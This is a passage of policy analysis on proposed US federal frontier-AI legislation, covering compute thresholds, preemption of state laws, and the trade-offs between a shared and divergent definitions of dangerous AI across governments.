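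According to CSIS, US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act on 4 June, pairing its frontier rules with a three-year suspension of state laws on AI development. The draft's definition of catastrophic risk uses the same casualty and damage figures as SB 53, according to a CQ-Roll Call story on ArcaMax. Fines would reach $1 million a day. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" among the draft's defined terms. If that became a real standard, officials could judge whether a company's safeguards were good enough, which SB 53 doesn't let them do.

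In July the two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original run and any later "substantial modification", according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. A frontier developer is any entity in interstate or foreign commerce that has trained or started training such a model. This wording might close the gap in the state laws that arises when one company does the initial training and another does the reinforcement learning. The second company could count as a frontier developer because it has trained a model whose total exceeds the threshold, and the summary doesn't require it to have used all the compute itself. Lawyers would probably dispute how much extra training is substantial.

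The bill's critical safety incidents include stolen weights, loss of control and harm from a catastrophic risk, according to the legislative tracker PolicyRisk. The sponsors want a uniform national standard to prevent "a patchwork of state regulations", the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte announced. A national standard would also let foreign regulators deal with one federal authority instead of three states. But the bill would keep the threshold at ten times the EU's, so the early Model X would remain outside American law. Its prospects are also poor for now. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the FRONTIER Act as still in committee that month.

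### The case for leaving the laws different

If governments share a single definition of dangerous AI, any dangerous model it misses will be missed in all of their countries. Suppose four governments each write their own test, and each test has a 30% chance of missing a dangerous model. If the errors are independent, the chance that all four miss it is 0.3^4, or about 0.8%. If the four share one test, the chance is 30%. But governments that want to act together need every law to cover the model, and a shared test makes that much more likely.

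| Chance that | Four independent definitions | One shared definition |
|---|---|---|
| at least one law covers the model | 99.2% | 70% |
| all four laws cover it | 24% | 70% |

Real laws aren't independent. New York and Illinois copied much of California's text, so the variety among these laws protects less than the table suggests. Most of the protection today comes from the EU's lower threshold. If the EU had adopted 10^26 for consistency, many of Anthropic's strongest models might now fall below every compute threshold.

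CSIS also worries that the duties everyone agrees on are the "minimum common denominator" that industry and governments could accept. Lawmakers dropped mandatory shutdown powers from the later bills, and New York dropped a ban on deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk. CSIS therefore sees the states as test beds whose results Congress should use. Illinois kept mandatory outside evaluation, while California and New York did not, so officials will be able to compare the results in a few years. A federal law that suspended all three states' laws too early would end that comparison.

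Supporters of a national standard argue that companies shouldn't have to follow several sets of rules for the same model. The burden is real but easy to exaggerate for large developers, because the laws CSIS compared impose most of the same duties. OpenAI already uses one document for both California and the EU.

Governments could remove much of the disagreement by standardising measurements while keeping their own thresholds. For example, the EU and California could count training compute by the same rules and record incidents in the same format, while the EU kept its threshold of 10^25 operations and California kept its threshold of 10^26. Each could then tell immediately whether its law covered a model reported to the other. They could also keep experimenting with different duties, and the results would be easier to compare.

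### Rivalry, secrecy and incentives

Mengesha would not make a common definition the priority. Safety policies focus on preventing accidents and neglect the capacity to respond to them jointly, which Mengesha attributes more to incentives than to vocabulary. A company that slows a release or pays for standby staff bears the whole cost, while everyone shares the benefit. Vague commitments also preserve a company's bargaining power with regulators and competitors. Even a perfect common definition would not change these incentives.

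Yet Mengesha also cites experiments suggesting that definitions matter more. Players had to contribute money together to avoid a simulated climate catastrophe. When they didn't know where the danger threshold lay, contributions collapsed, even among players who wanted to cooperate and understood the stakes. Each expected the others to hold back. An agreed AI threshold might therefore weaken rivalry a little by helping governments predict when the others would act. The players weren't rival states with secrets to protect, so the effect may well be smaller in practice.

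The list of signatories in Paris is better evidence that politics comes before definitions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but the US and Chinese governments did not. The American companies have promised to support independent evaluation of their models, but another export order like the one in June could stop foreign evaluators from testing them, even if the governments involved agreed on definitions.
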